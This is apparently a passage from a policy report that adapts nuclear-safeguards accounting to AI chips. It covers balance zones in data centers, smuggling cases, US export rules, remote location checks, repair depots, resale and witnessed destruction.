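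It makes sense to read the accelerators' identities at the two ends of the journey, where the servers have to run anyway. The builder powers on each finished server to test it, and could save the list of accelerators during this test, then seal the case. The data center would check the seal and read the list again on installation. If the lists match, weak checks in between have done no harm. If they differ, the seal and carton records from each handover narrow down where the contents changed. A seal on the case is more useful than one on the carton because distributors often repack servers.

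The servers worth sampling and opening are those that get no second reading because they sit in a distributor's warehouse for months or never reach a registered data center.

### What boundary counts would have caught

Hendrichs told CNA that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the previous two years had passed through Southeast Asia. Two criminal cases from 2026 and an investigation already under way in 2025 show where counting chips might have helped. The descriptions below are based on press accounts of allegations.

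On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with papers for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español. Neither a count at the sender's dock nor a forwarder's scan of the cartons would have found anything wrong, because real servers left in the declared quantity. But no zone in Malaysia or Singapore would have confirmed the delivery, so the servers would have become overdue in the transit account. If the named buyer had falsely confirmed receipt, the shortage would have moved to the buyer's books and appeared at its next physical inventory.

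In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, as HeadTopics reports. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* describes the matter as a scheme to smuggle servers to China. It also reports that NVIDIA denies any awareness of it, and that two senators asked for a halt to licenses covering intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. The article does not describe how the servers traveled, so there are two possibilities to consider:

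- If they left the builder as recorded sales to an intermediary, the builder's balance would have closed. The intermediary's inventory would have been short, or its onward shipments would have had no matching receipts.
- If they left the builder without a record, the builder's own physical inventory would have been short.

In both versions, the chips did arrive at the server builder, so a chip supplier that compared only its own deliveries with its customers' receipts would have seen no discrepancy. Insiders can also falsify their own company's counts, which is a reason for the verifying body to attend some of them.

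Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is a harder case. According to HeadTopics, authorities have investigated for over two years whether it diverted chips to China, NVIDIA says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and the United States put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The delivery counts would have matched even if chips later left its data centers for China, and only a later inventory would have revealed the loss. Every count would have matched if Chinese customers only rented the computing power remotely, because no chip would have moved.

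### US rules on shipments to Southeast Asia

For more than two years, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced AI chips for their data centers without a US license. That ended on November 19, 2026, when the BIS rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop buyers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It is an interim final rule, so it is in force while BIS collects comments until January 19, 2027.

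A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out the main terms for shipments:

- Sending advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license. So does transferring them within one of those countries.
- The requirement does not apply if the final recipient or user has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent company, in the United States. The exporter must then file monthly reports.
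- Goods already on their way on November 19 can go ahead under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.
- The Commerce Department can add more countries.

Under a separate requirement, exporters need a license for any destination country if they know the chips are going to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other places. Data centers that already provided a significant amount before the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue.

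The requirement for transfers within a country comes closest to an accounting boundary, because a Malaysian distributor now needs permission to pass a server to a Malaysian data center. But a license authorizes a transfer in advance and does not show that the goods arrived. The monthly reports have a similar limit, since they come from the exporter. A verifying body would need matching reports from the recipients to use them in a balance.

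A license check at the border cannot detect chips that leave without an application. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that Washington is sending export-control officers to its embassies to police smuggling, and suggests that the new rule could set off a rush to smuggle chips already in Malaysia into China. Officers could find out whether chips were missing by counting those in Malaysian warehouses and data centers, but only if someone had also counted them before the rush began.

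## Drawing zones in data centers

AI chips spend most of their working lives in data centers. At a fuel plant, the flow over a balance period can exceed the stock, but in a data center tens of thousands of chips may stay in place for years while a few hundred are moved in or out. Most of the accounting work is therefore showing that the chips are still there.

An accounting boundary could enclose the whole site, a hall (a room of server racks) or the locked cage around one tenant's racks. These options come from applying the safeguards criteria to data centers, and no published chip proposal appears to choose between them.

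Zones are easy to draw when one company runs the building and owns everything in it. But many data centers use colocation, in which several companies lease racks in the same building and share power, cooling and network connections. Drudge Retort's *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, a reposted excerpt from a longer article, puts colocation at more than 90 percent of public data centers but only about a fifth of global computing capacity.

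Companies that own chips may depend on several others. A neocloud, which specializes in renting out AI computing power, typically needs lenders, a customer under contract and rented space in someone else's data center, as SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* explains. One neocloud, QumulusAI, has servers in both rented and company-owned buildings, according to Converge Digest. A zone containing everything QumulusAI owned would cover more than one building, so no one could count all its chips at a single entrance.

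### What each boundary shows in a shared building

Suppose a building has two halls and three tenants, and each server holds eight accelerators. The invented figures below give the stock at the end of a year, including each tenant's spares.

| Cage | Hall | Book inventory | Physical inventory | Inventory difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant A, first cage | 1 | 4,000 | 3,992 | 8 |
| Tenant B | 1 | 2,000 | 2,008 | −8 |
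| Tenant A, second cage | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Tenant C | 2 | 3,000 | 2,984 | 16 |
| Whole site | | 10,000 | 9,984 | 16 |

With one zone for the whole site, the verifying body would learn that 16 accelerators were missing, but not from which part of the site. A zone for each hall would show that Hall 2 was 16 short and Hall 1 balanced. Separate zones for the cages in Hall 1 would also show that one of A's servers was in B's cage, which doesn't change the hall's total.

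The misplaced server may be a technician's mistake, and its chips never left the building. The misplacement would matter more if the agreement limited how much computing power each company could hold, because B has eight accelerators that do not appear in its books.

Smaller zones also disclose more about lawful business. If A moved 50 servers from its first cage to its second, the move would require no report under a site zone, but under hall or cage zones it would be reported as a decrease of 400 accelerators in one zone and an equal increase in the other. With cage zones, the verifying body would also learn how many chips each tenant had.

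The whole site is the best default zone because deliveries for every tenant pass through the same few doors, which makes its boundary the easiest to watch. Cage doors are worse flow points, especially if the Drudge Retort excerpt is right that short-term contractors constantly swap servers in shared buildings. Each cage can still be an inventory point within the site's zone. The annual listing would then show the shortage in C's cage and the misplaced server in B's, and no one would have to report moves between cages during the year.

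In a shared building, the landlord controls the outer doors but may have no right to enter the cages, while the tenants know what is in their cages but do not control the dock. A site zone would pass both tests for an accounting area only if the landlord recorded everything at the dock and the leases required tenants to open their cages for a count. If a tenant refused, or if the agreement set limits for each company, the cage would need to be its own zone with a guarded door. A hall is worth treating as a zone mainly when it has its own loading entrance, or when the operator has shut it down and inspectors have sealed it.

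### Why moves between racks stay inside the boundary

Technicians move servers to spread heat and power, replace faulty machines with spares and regroup equipment for new customers. If they moved 25 of the building's 1,250 servers each week, there would be 1,300 moves a year. If every rack were a zone, each move would require two entries, or 2,600 a year, even though the number of accelerators in the building would not change. Any entry could contain a mistake, so many of the discrepancies in the rack accounts would probably be clerical errors.

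The operator should still log each server's position and the modules inside it so that inspectors can find a particular accelerator. These records can stay on site, like a nuclear operator's records of movements within an area.

### Five measurement points

| Point | Kind | What staff count | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving dock | Flow | Accelerators arriving in servers or as loose modules, including those back from repair | Sender's list; intact seals; identities read when the server first runs |
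| Spares store | Inventory | Unused accelerators, with failed ones on a separate line | Store ledger; seals on unopened boxes; serial numbers from a sample |
| Installed racks | Inventory | Accelerators in every server, whether or not it is running | Position log; management software; inspectors' own readings |
| Outgoing repairs | Flow | Accelerators sent to a named repairer | Last identity reading; repair ticket; repairer's receipt |
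| Outgoing retirements | Flow | Accelerators sold, scrapped or sent for destruction | Last identity reading; buyer's receipt or proof of destruction |

Checking a delivery may take weeks, because staff usually cannot read the accelerators' identities until the servers are running. If the identities then differ from the server builder's list, and the seals were intact until installation, the discrepancy is a shipper/receiver difference rather than a loss inside the building.

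The spares store needs the closest attention because a missing spare interrupts nobody's work, while a customer would soon notice a missing working server. Repairs and retirements need separate key measurement points because a chip sent for repair should come back, or the repairer should account for it. If staff recorded both as shipments, they wouldn't know which chips to expect back.

In the example, the site started the year with 9,600 accelerators, received 800, sent 160 for repair and retired 240. Its book inventory is therefore 9,600 + 800 − 160 − 240 = 10,000.

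### Taking the physical inventory

No published procedure for counting accelerators in a data center appears to exist. The nuclear procedure could be adapted in five steps:

1. **Freeze movements.** At an agreed hour, the operator stops deliveries, dispatches and moves between racks. The servers keep running, and staff leave any that fail where they are.
2. **List the items.** The operator gives inspectors a list of every accelerator, with its model, identifier, server and position, and cannot change the list afterward.
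3. **Count the racks.** Teams count the servers in each row, then check the spares stores and the dock.
4. **Read a sample of identities.** Inspectors choose servers at random and compare the accelerators inside with the list.
5. **Reconcile.** The operator and inspectors compare the count with the book inventory and investigate any difference.

The freeze can be short, since four teams could count 1,184 installed servers in about five hours at one minute per server. If a company has several sites, inspectors should freeze them all at once so that one site can't borrow servers from another for the count.

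Inspectors should draw the sample both from the list, as Baker suggests, and from the racks. Checking listed entries against the racks would expose chips that are recorded but not present, and checking servers against the list would expose undeclared chips.

Because the operator controls the management software, inspectors need their own readings from the sample. Suppose the operator has put dummies in 24 of the 1,184 installed servers to hide the loss of 192 accelerators. Inspectors who check 107 servers have about a 90 percent chance of choosing at least one of the 24. If only one server contains dummies, the chance is 9 percent. Reading chips through their test pins would probably take all 107 servers out of service, so operators would have good reason to prefer a method that works while the chips are running.

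In the example, the teams find 9,472 accelerators in the racks and 488 in the spares stores, a total of 9,960, which is 40 fewer than the book inventory of 10,000. They find 24 of the 40 in three servers on the dock, which staff had recorded as received before the freeze but had not unpacked. The other 16 are still missing after staff check the repair tickets and shipping records. They are listed as the contents of two servers in C's cage. They remain in the accounts as an inventory difference, because correcting the books to match the count would hide the loss.

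### Krawec's hardware inventory reports

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a Hardware Inventory Report as the AI equivalent of the physical inventory listing. The report is close to the list in the second step. She examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programs and considers whether each could have an AI equivalent.

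AI developers or data center operators would list all the hardware in use at a data center, including chips, host processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. They would send the list confidentially to a central verification authority, much as states send their declarations to the IAEA.

Krawec rates the general feasibility of this idea as "Low", compared with "High" for a database of open-source information about AI and "Medium" for voluntary reporting by developers. Her objection is that the inventory reports would need a central body with the power to make companies submit them, and no such body exists. She calls the idea conceptually sound and does not argue that the hardware would be especially hard to count. A national regulator could therefore demand similar reports from companies under its authority without waiting for an international body.

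For a chip balance, the report would have to cover spares as well as hardware "in use", because theft is least likely to attract attention in the spares store. The balance would exclude cooling equipment, but a hall with far more cooling than its declared chips needed would be worth inspecting.

### Checking chips remotely

Between physical inventories, a verifying body could ask running chips to identify themselves over a network. The main method measures the delay of their replies and works as follows:

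1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay also limits how far away the chip can be:

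d ≤ ct/2

Here d is the distance, t the round-trip time and c the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. That rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because an operator can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A slow reply may only mean that the network is congested.

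*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper, found delay-based methods the most promising. Satellite positioning is less suitable because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Transformer reports that the delay method has worked in a demonstration with H100 chips. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that a full system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The demonstration used Google's existing cloud servers, so the cost might be lower.

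Remote checks could cover every connected accelerator each day, while an annual inventory might read the accelerator identities in only about a hundred servers. Remote checks would also help date a loss. If the 16 missing accelerators in the example had all stopped replying on March 14, investigators could start with that week's dock records.

However, the location is too imprecise to replace a count. An extra delay of 0.1 milliseconds adds 15 kilometers to the possible distance, so the method may confirm the country but usually not the building. The signing key is another weakness. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key, then use another device near the landmark server to respond in place of a chip that had been moved abroad. They propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware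 instead, and report up to 100 percent accuracy in re-identifying GPUs, though only in small-scale tests.

The main limitation is still that chips cannot reply while they are switched off, in storage or in transit, according to an El Español article that draws on reporting by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Accounting for spares and goods in transit therefore depends on counts, seals and matching records. A data center disconnected from outside networks for security would also need on-site inspections.

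A missing reply could mean that a chip has failed, that staff have moved it to the spares store, or that someone has stolen it. In the example, the 488 spares are nearly 5 percent of the stock, and none of them would reply. One solution is to require the operator to show inspectors any accelerator that has not replied for, say, 30 days.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence could do some of this work. It became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers install a program on their servers that reads data such as the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload, errors and firmware, and sends it to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. In its technical description, NVIDIA says the program cannot change a server's configuration and that customers can inspect its source code.

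NVIDIA's tool lets customers view their GPUs by "compute zone", its term for a group of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. Unlike an accounting zone, a compute zone has no measured transfers or physical count. The tool also lists only servers the customer has enrolled, so a verifying body would need to compare its list with the book inventory and ask to see any accelerators missing from the tool's list.

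The tool can also verify GPUs through attestation. Each GPU signs measurements of its configuration using a certificate on the device, and NVIDIA's service compares them with the expected values. These checks run daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The tool can monitor older Hopper GPUs, including the H100, but cannot attest them.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which would let them verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. NVIDIA also said that the tool covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that the company would continue its own checks at customers' sites after shipment. For comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

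TecnoAndroid reports that NVIDIA gave no start date and did not explain exactly how audits would verify location. According to TRT World, an NVIDIA official said in late 2025 that the tool, which was then unreleased and planned to be optional, would estimate location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has also not disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that fail to comply.

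Some companies may adopt the tool voluntarily if it helps them get export licenses. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server seller International Computer Concepts, said his company would do so. An international verification body would probably want more independent evidence, because NVIDIA sells the chips, runs the service that checks them and carries out some of the site visits.

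### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of monitoring for exported chips. It had not become law as of December 4, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

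Congressional leaders have since approved adding it to the final defense bill, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They had not yet released the text, and Congress, which has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, still had to pass this one.

Eastland reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Standard reports that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

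The reference to inventory monitoring might allow companies to rely partly on physical counts. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the bill permits periodic on-site audits for data centers without outside connections. In *The Chip Security Act*, the group also quotes a provision that the bill does not require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The final text could differ from the version the group describes.

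Industry groups told the House committee in July 2025 that the tracking requirements were burdensome and called for a feasibility review first, Transformer reports. Critics also fear that foreign customers would distrust chips with tracking features and buy Chinese ones instead. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the argument that tracking is infeasible but does not address the concern about trust. The bill's requirement would cover only chips sent abroad, so a US data center would not have to account for chips bought domestically.

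## Handling repair depots, retirement and destruction

A data center that sends a faulty module for repair may get a different one back. The repair depot may also move a working package from a damaged board to a sound one, and the rebuilt board may carry a new serial number. Records based on board serial numbers would then show one accelerator disappearing and an unknown one arriving. Only counting accelerators would avoid this discrepancy, but it would not reveal whether someone had used the repair to swap a new chip for an old one.

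No published proposal appears to cover these events. The design below extrapolates from the safeguards rules and what NVIDIA publishes about its returns.

### How NVIDIA handles returns

NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) covers the servers that the company sells under its own DGX brand. Together with NVIDIA's guide to its support service, it describes a return in four steps:

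1. The customer opens a support case, and NVIDIA checks that the product has paid support. The support record may include the serial number.
2. A support engineer troubleshoots the fault with the customer. If the hardware needs replacing, NVIDIA issues a return material authorization (RMA) for a part or the whole product.
3. NVIDIA ships a new or refurbished replacement by the next business day, possibly before the customer has sent anything back.
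4. The customer has ten days from delivery to hand the faulty item to the carrier. After that, NVIDIA bills the customer for the replacement, unless it has extended the deadline or waived the return.

A customer can legitimately hold both the original module and its replacement for several days. A customer willing to pay for the unreturned module can keep both permanently, so the warranty is a possible way to buy extra accelerators.

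Some customers never return the faulty part. NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* describes an option to keep components that may hold sensitive data. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* (2018) describes an early version of this option, which let customers who upgraded a DGX-1 server keep the whole tray of old GPUs.

NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025) require customers with a GPU hardware fault to arrange the replacement through the server's manufacturer, so a faulty module doesn't always go to NVIDIA.

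Modules may also move before anyone requests a return. NVIDIA's *RMA Process*, a 2023 guide for its older Tesla boards, recommends testing a good board in the suspect server and the suspect board in another server. These tests help show whether the fault is in the board or the server, but they make the data center's position log wrong unless staff record each move.

### A zone for each depot

A depot should have its own accounting zone because it holds chips from many customers, keeps a stock of replacements and changes which packages are on which boards. It would need six key measurement points:

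| Point | Kind | What the depot records |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Flow | Faulty modules from customers and new stock from the manufacturer, with package identifiers and repair tickets |
| Exchange stock | Inventory | Working modules ready to go out as replacements |
| Rework | Inventory | Modules and loose packages under test or repair |
| Return | Flow | Modules sent to customers, whether repaired originals or replacements |
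| Scrap store | Inventory | Dead packages awaiting destruction |
| Destruction | Flow | Packages destroyed in front of an inspector |

The depot should read the package identifiers on arrival and before dispatch. Moving a package between boards doesn't change the zone's total, but the depot should still report it, as nuclear operators report rebatching. The entry would list the packages on each board before and after the work. If a board gets a new serial number, the entry would also list its old and new serial numbers.

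NVIDIA has more than 50 service centers. Some may hold only spare parts, but any that keep accelerators would need a zone.

### One module through a swap

In this invented example, a data center has 10,000 packages and a depot has 500. Module M1 carries two packages, P1 and P2, and P2 has failed. The depot sends module M2, also with two packages, as a replacement. Packages being shipped are counted in the transit account.

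| Day | Event | Data center | In transit | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opening books | 10,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 1 | Depot sends M2 | 10,000 | 2 | 498 |
| 2 | Data center confirms receipt of M2 | 10,002 | 0 | 498 |
| 9 | Data center sends M1 | 10,000 | 2 | 498 |
| 11 | Depot confirms receipt of M1 | 10,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 25 | Depot moves P1 to another board, M3 | 10,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 60 | Depot destroys P2 | 10,000 | 0 | 499 |

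If the data center treated the swap as an even exchange and made no entries, an operator could take M1 out of the building, install M2 in its place and still pass a count of 10,000. With separate entries, the books stand at 10,002 until the depot's receipt or an inspector's count shows where M1 is.

When M3 goes to a second customer, that customer's list will include P1, which inspectors last saw in the first data center. Without the depot's day 25 record of the move, P1 would look like a stolen chip.

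### How many chips a depot would handle

Most published failure rates count interruptions to a computing job, and many interruptions don't lead to a replacement. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 504 NVIDIA B200 accelerators that trained a language model in late 2025. Over 55 days the operators recorded 17 failures, ten of them GPU errors with an identifying code. The listed remedy for each of the ten was to reset the GPU, reboot the server or restart the job.

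Some faults call for a new GPU. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois from January 2022 to May 2024. Engineers there replace a GPU if it repeatedly fails to substitute spare memory rows for faulty ones.

Two large training runs at Meta give rates that are easier to scale up. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPU or its memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 3.3 faults per 100 GPUs per year. The earlier run, which trained Llama 3, had 220 such faults on about 16,000 GPUs in 54 days, according to Lockwood. That is about 9 per 100 GPUs per year.

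The number of GPUs replaced can be estimated for Titan, a supercomputer with much older GPUs. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) analyzes records of more than 30,000 GPUs, but the layout in *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has room for only 19,200 at a time. At least 10,800 must therefore have been replacements, or about 8 percent of the machine per year if the records span seven years. According to *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025), the data include serial numbers and locations from inventory runs and failure logs between 2012 and 2019, so it is evidently possible to track individual GPUs through a large machine for years.

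If every fault led to a replacement, a depot serving 100,000 accelerators would handle the following numbers:

| Basis | Fleet and period | Yearly rate | Accelerators per year | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs; about 74 days, implied by the figures | 3.3% | 3,300 | 63 |
| Titan | Up to 19,200 GPUs; 2012–2019 | 8% | 8,000 | 154 |
| Llama 3 | About 16,000 GPUs; 54 days | 9% | 9,000 | 173 |

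The true flow could be lower, since a reboot clears many faults. Club386's *Nvidia GPU warranty claims rise sharply, costing the company $894M in 2025* suggests that under 1 percent of NVIDIA's graphics cards needed repair or replacement, though its figures include gaming cards and come from comparing claims with sales. The flow could also be higher, because when one package on a two-package board fails, the working one goes to the depot too.

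*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair. If these rates are for eight-GPU servers, 100,000 accelerators would have 3,000 to 7,500 server failures per year, close to the range in the table.

Each swap requires four entries, so 3,300 swaps a year would produce 13,200 entries, a small load for accounting software. Slow repairs are a bigger problem. If each faulty accelerator stayed at the depot for 30 days, the depot would hold between 270 and 740 at any time. *SIGMA* (2025), which covers a platform with up to 2,144 accelerators, reports that repair time depended mainly on the schedule of the outside company that serviced them. The same chips may also return repeatedly. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair.

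### Independent shops and restricted chips

NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so other companies do it. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2025) describes about a dozen small firms that fix H100s, A100s and other chips. The repairs are legal in China, although the United States has banned sales of H100s and A100s there since 2022.

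One firm in Shenzhen began working on AI chips in late 2024 and said it repairs up to 500 per month, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. It has a test room with space for 256 servers. A second firm said it could repair up to 200 per month, charging about a tenth of the chip's original price. Repairs include diagnosing faults in circuit boards and memory and replacing broken parts.

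Together, the two firms could repair 8,400 chips per year, about as many as the table gives for a depot serving 100,000 accelerators. The stock they actually serve could be much smaller or larger, depending on the repair rate. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which implies repairing 20 to 50 percent of the stock each year. At 50 percent, 8,400 repairs would come from a stock of only 16,800 chips, while at 3.3 percent they would come from about 255,000. The firms were also anonymous and described their capacity, which may exceed their actual output.

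The report is better evidence that chips missing from the accounts can stay in use. An NVIDIA spokesperson called using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the demand for repairs suggests that many owners disagree. A verifying body should therefore not assume that missing chips will soon wear out.

If China joined an accounting agreement, these shops would need to register and to check each arriving chip's identity against the accounts. A chip with no recorded holder, or one that another zone had declared destroyed, would prompt an investigation. Shop owners would have little reason to report such chips if doing so drove away most of their customers, so inspectors would have to check the shops' stock themselves.

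### Boards kept for parts

Depots may keep faulty boards for parts. The closest nuclear category is retained waste, the IAEA's term for material from processing or an accident that an operator stores because it cannot be recovered for the time being. Retained waste stays at the material balance area and under safeguards, but it is not counted in the area's inventory.

Moving material into retained waste lowers the inventory, and moving it back raises it. The amount in retained waste is everything moved in minus everything moved back. When a batch returns, the operator calculates its contents using the same factors as in the original transfer, so the two figures are consistent.

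Boards kept for parts fit this category badly, because someone is keeping them to recover something. Any working package still on a board belongs in ordinary stock, and a board with no packages left has nothing to count. Excluding boards with dead packages from the inventory would gain little, since people can count dead packages as exactly as working ones. These boards should stay in the inventory on a separate line.

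A depot could hide working chips by moving them onto a list outside the main inventory. Suppose it moves 2,000 packages onto that list in a year, returns 150 to stock and destroys 1,200, which should leave 650. If inspectors count only the main inventory, the depot could sell 300 of those 650 to an independent repair shop and its balance would still close.

To find the missing 300, inspectors should check the shelves as they would check rejected dies at a fab. They could use the fault logs to choose some of the packages to retest, since a package whose last recorded error required only a reset may still work.

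The same rules should apply to data centers that keep faulty boards to protect their data. Destruction should suit many of these data centers, since it destroys the data too.

### Selling old accelerators

An accelerator that is outdated for one owner may still be useful to another. According to the blogger Goedecke, the chief executive of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, claimed in February 2026 that AWS had never retired a server containing A100s, a model from 2020. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, ran more than 27,000 of the older V100 GPUs from 2018 to 2024.

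Resale should therefore count as a transfer. Suppose a data center replaces 5,000 accelerators, sells 4,600 to a broker and sends 400 for destruction. The 4,600 pass through the transit account to the broker's zone, and later to the zones of the broker's customers. Only the 400 should leave the accounts permanently, and only after they are destroyed. If the data center could record all 5,000 as retired, 4,600 working accelerators would drop out of the accounts without any theft or false count.

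A broker would need to belong to a zone, perhaps the shared zone for small resellers, before it could take delivery. NVIDIA's records could not replace this rule, because the company ends its support when a product changes hands. NVIDIA also audits some customers' installed products every year, but the audit determines how much support those customers must buy, so they have a reason to leave products out.

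### Evidence of destruction

Before a chip leaves the accounts for good, the verifying body should have evidence of which chip it was and of its destruction, and should keep a record of both. One procedure would be:

1. **Read the identity.** The inspector reads the package's identifier, and the die identifiers where possible, and compares them with the accounts. If the GPU doesn't respond, staff should reboot the server and try again. Lablup lists a reboot as the remedy even for a GPU that has "fallen off the bus". If that fails, the outer markings and earlier readings are the fallback.
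2. **Watch the destruction.** The machine must break the dies themselves. Someone could move an intact package from a broken board to a new one, and a single hole drilled through a two-die package might miss one of the dies. Shredding the package into pieces a few millimeters across would destroy both.
3. **Keep the record.** The verifying body keeps the identifiers, date, place, method and names of the witnesses for as long as chips of that model remain useful. If a destroyed chip's identifier appears again, either someone faked the destruction or someone copied the identifier.

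A depot could collect dead packages under seal and destroy them in batches. At one minute per reading, an inspector could identify 250 packages in a little over four hours. The inspector should stay with the packages until the machine has destroyed them, or someone could swap them after the reading.

Some chips will be impossible to identify, for example after a fire. A possible model is the nuclear additional protocol, an agreement under which states give the IAEA more information than basic safeguards require. States with such an agreement must keep reporting the location of certain waste containing plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 even after safeguards on it have ended, and must give 180 days' notice before processing it further. Burned chips could similarly stay on a list, with their location and last confirmed identities, until an inspector has watched someone shred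 the remains.

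## Agreeing the zones and counting the chips that already exist

An accounting zone needs agreed boundaries and an opening count of its chips before it can produce a balance. In nuclear safeguards, each plant's facility attachment sets the boundaries, and the opening count comes from a single report covering the whole country.

### How a nuclear plant gets its areas

The usual order is:

1. The operator describes the plant in a design information questionnaire, and the national authority sends it to the IAEA.
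2. The operator or the IAEA proposes material balance areas and key measurement points.
3. The state and the IAEA negotiate over the proposal.
4. They record the result in the facility attachment.

*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) lists what the questionnaire must cover. The operator gives the plant's purpose, capacity and location, and describes its layout and the route nuclear material takes through it. The operator also describes the features relevant to accounting and to the use of seals and cameras, and the procedures for measuring flows and taking inventories.

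The IAEA must receive this information as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new plant. Since 1992, the IAEA's Board of Governors has also required states to send preliminary information as soon as they decide to build a plant or authorize its construction. Durst and colleagues say that most of the answers are already in the designer's early drawings and reports. They add that some plants later needed costly alterations to accommodate inspectors.

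Under its model agreement, the IAEA uses the design information to determine the material balance areas. In practice, Durst and colleagues write, the operator typically defines the areas and key measurement points, using similar plants as models and taking advice from the IAEA. This saves time, but it also lets the operator propose a boundary that hides a weak spot. The IAEA can visit the plant to verify the design information, and it must agree to the attachment.

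Facility attachments belong to a set of documents called the subsidiary arrangements, which the state and the IAEA should try to bring into force within 90 days of the main agreement. If they take longer, the IAEA can still apply the agreement's procedures to the material in its inventory, so a state can't postpone inspections by arguing about boundaries.

If a state subdivides an agreed area for its own purposes, it must keep the agreed key measurement points. For example, a regulator could keep three accounts for a fuel plant that the IAEA treats as one area, and receive reports of movements between the stores and the process line without those reports going to the IAEA. The plant would still have to weigh material at the points named in the attachment.

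### The same steps for chip plants and data centers

No published chip proposal appears to set out this procedure, so the version below extrapolates from the nuclear one.

A packaging plant would describe its products, its monthly capacity, the route from wafer receiving to the shipping dock, and the places where it stores tested dies and rejects. It would also explain how its production software records each lot.

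A data center would describe its halls, cages, docks and spares stores, and say who controls each. It would also state the size of its power supply, which offers a rough check on the number of chips. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, and Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a whole AI data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips. A site that declares 10,000 H100s should therefore need about 14 megawatts. If it has a 40-megawatt connection, inspectors should ask what the other 26 megawatts are for.

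New data centers could follow the 1992 rule, with preliminary information due when the owner decides to build. Existing sites already hold chips, so they need a fixed deadline, for which US practice offers a precedent. The United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible nuclear facilities, and once the IAEA selects one, the national authority must provide a completed questionnaire within 45 days, according to Durst and colleagues.

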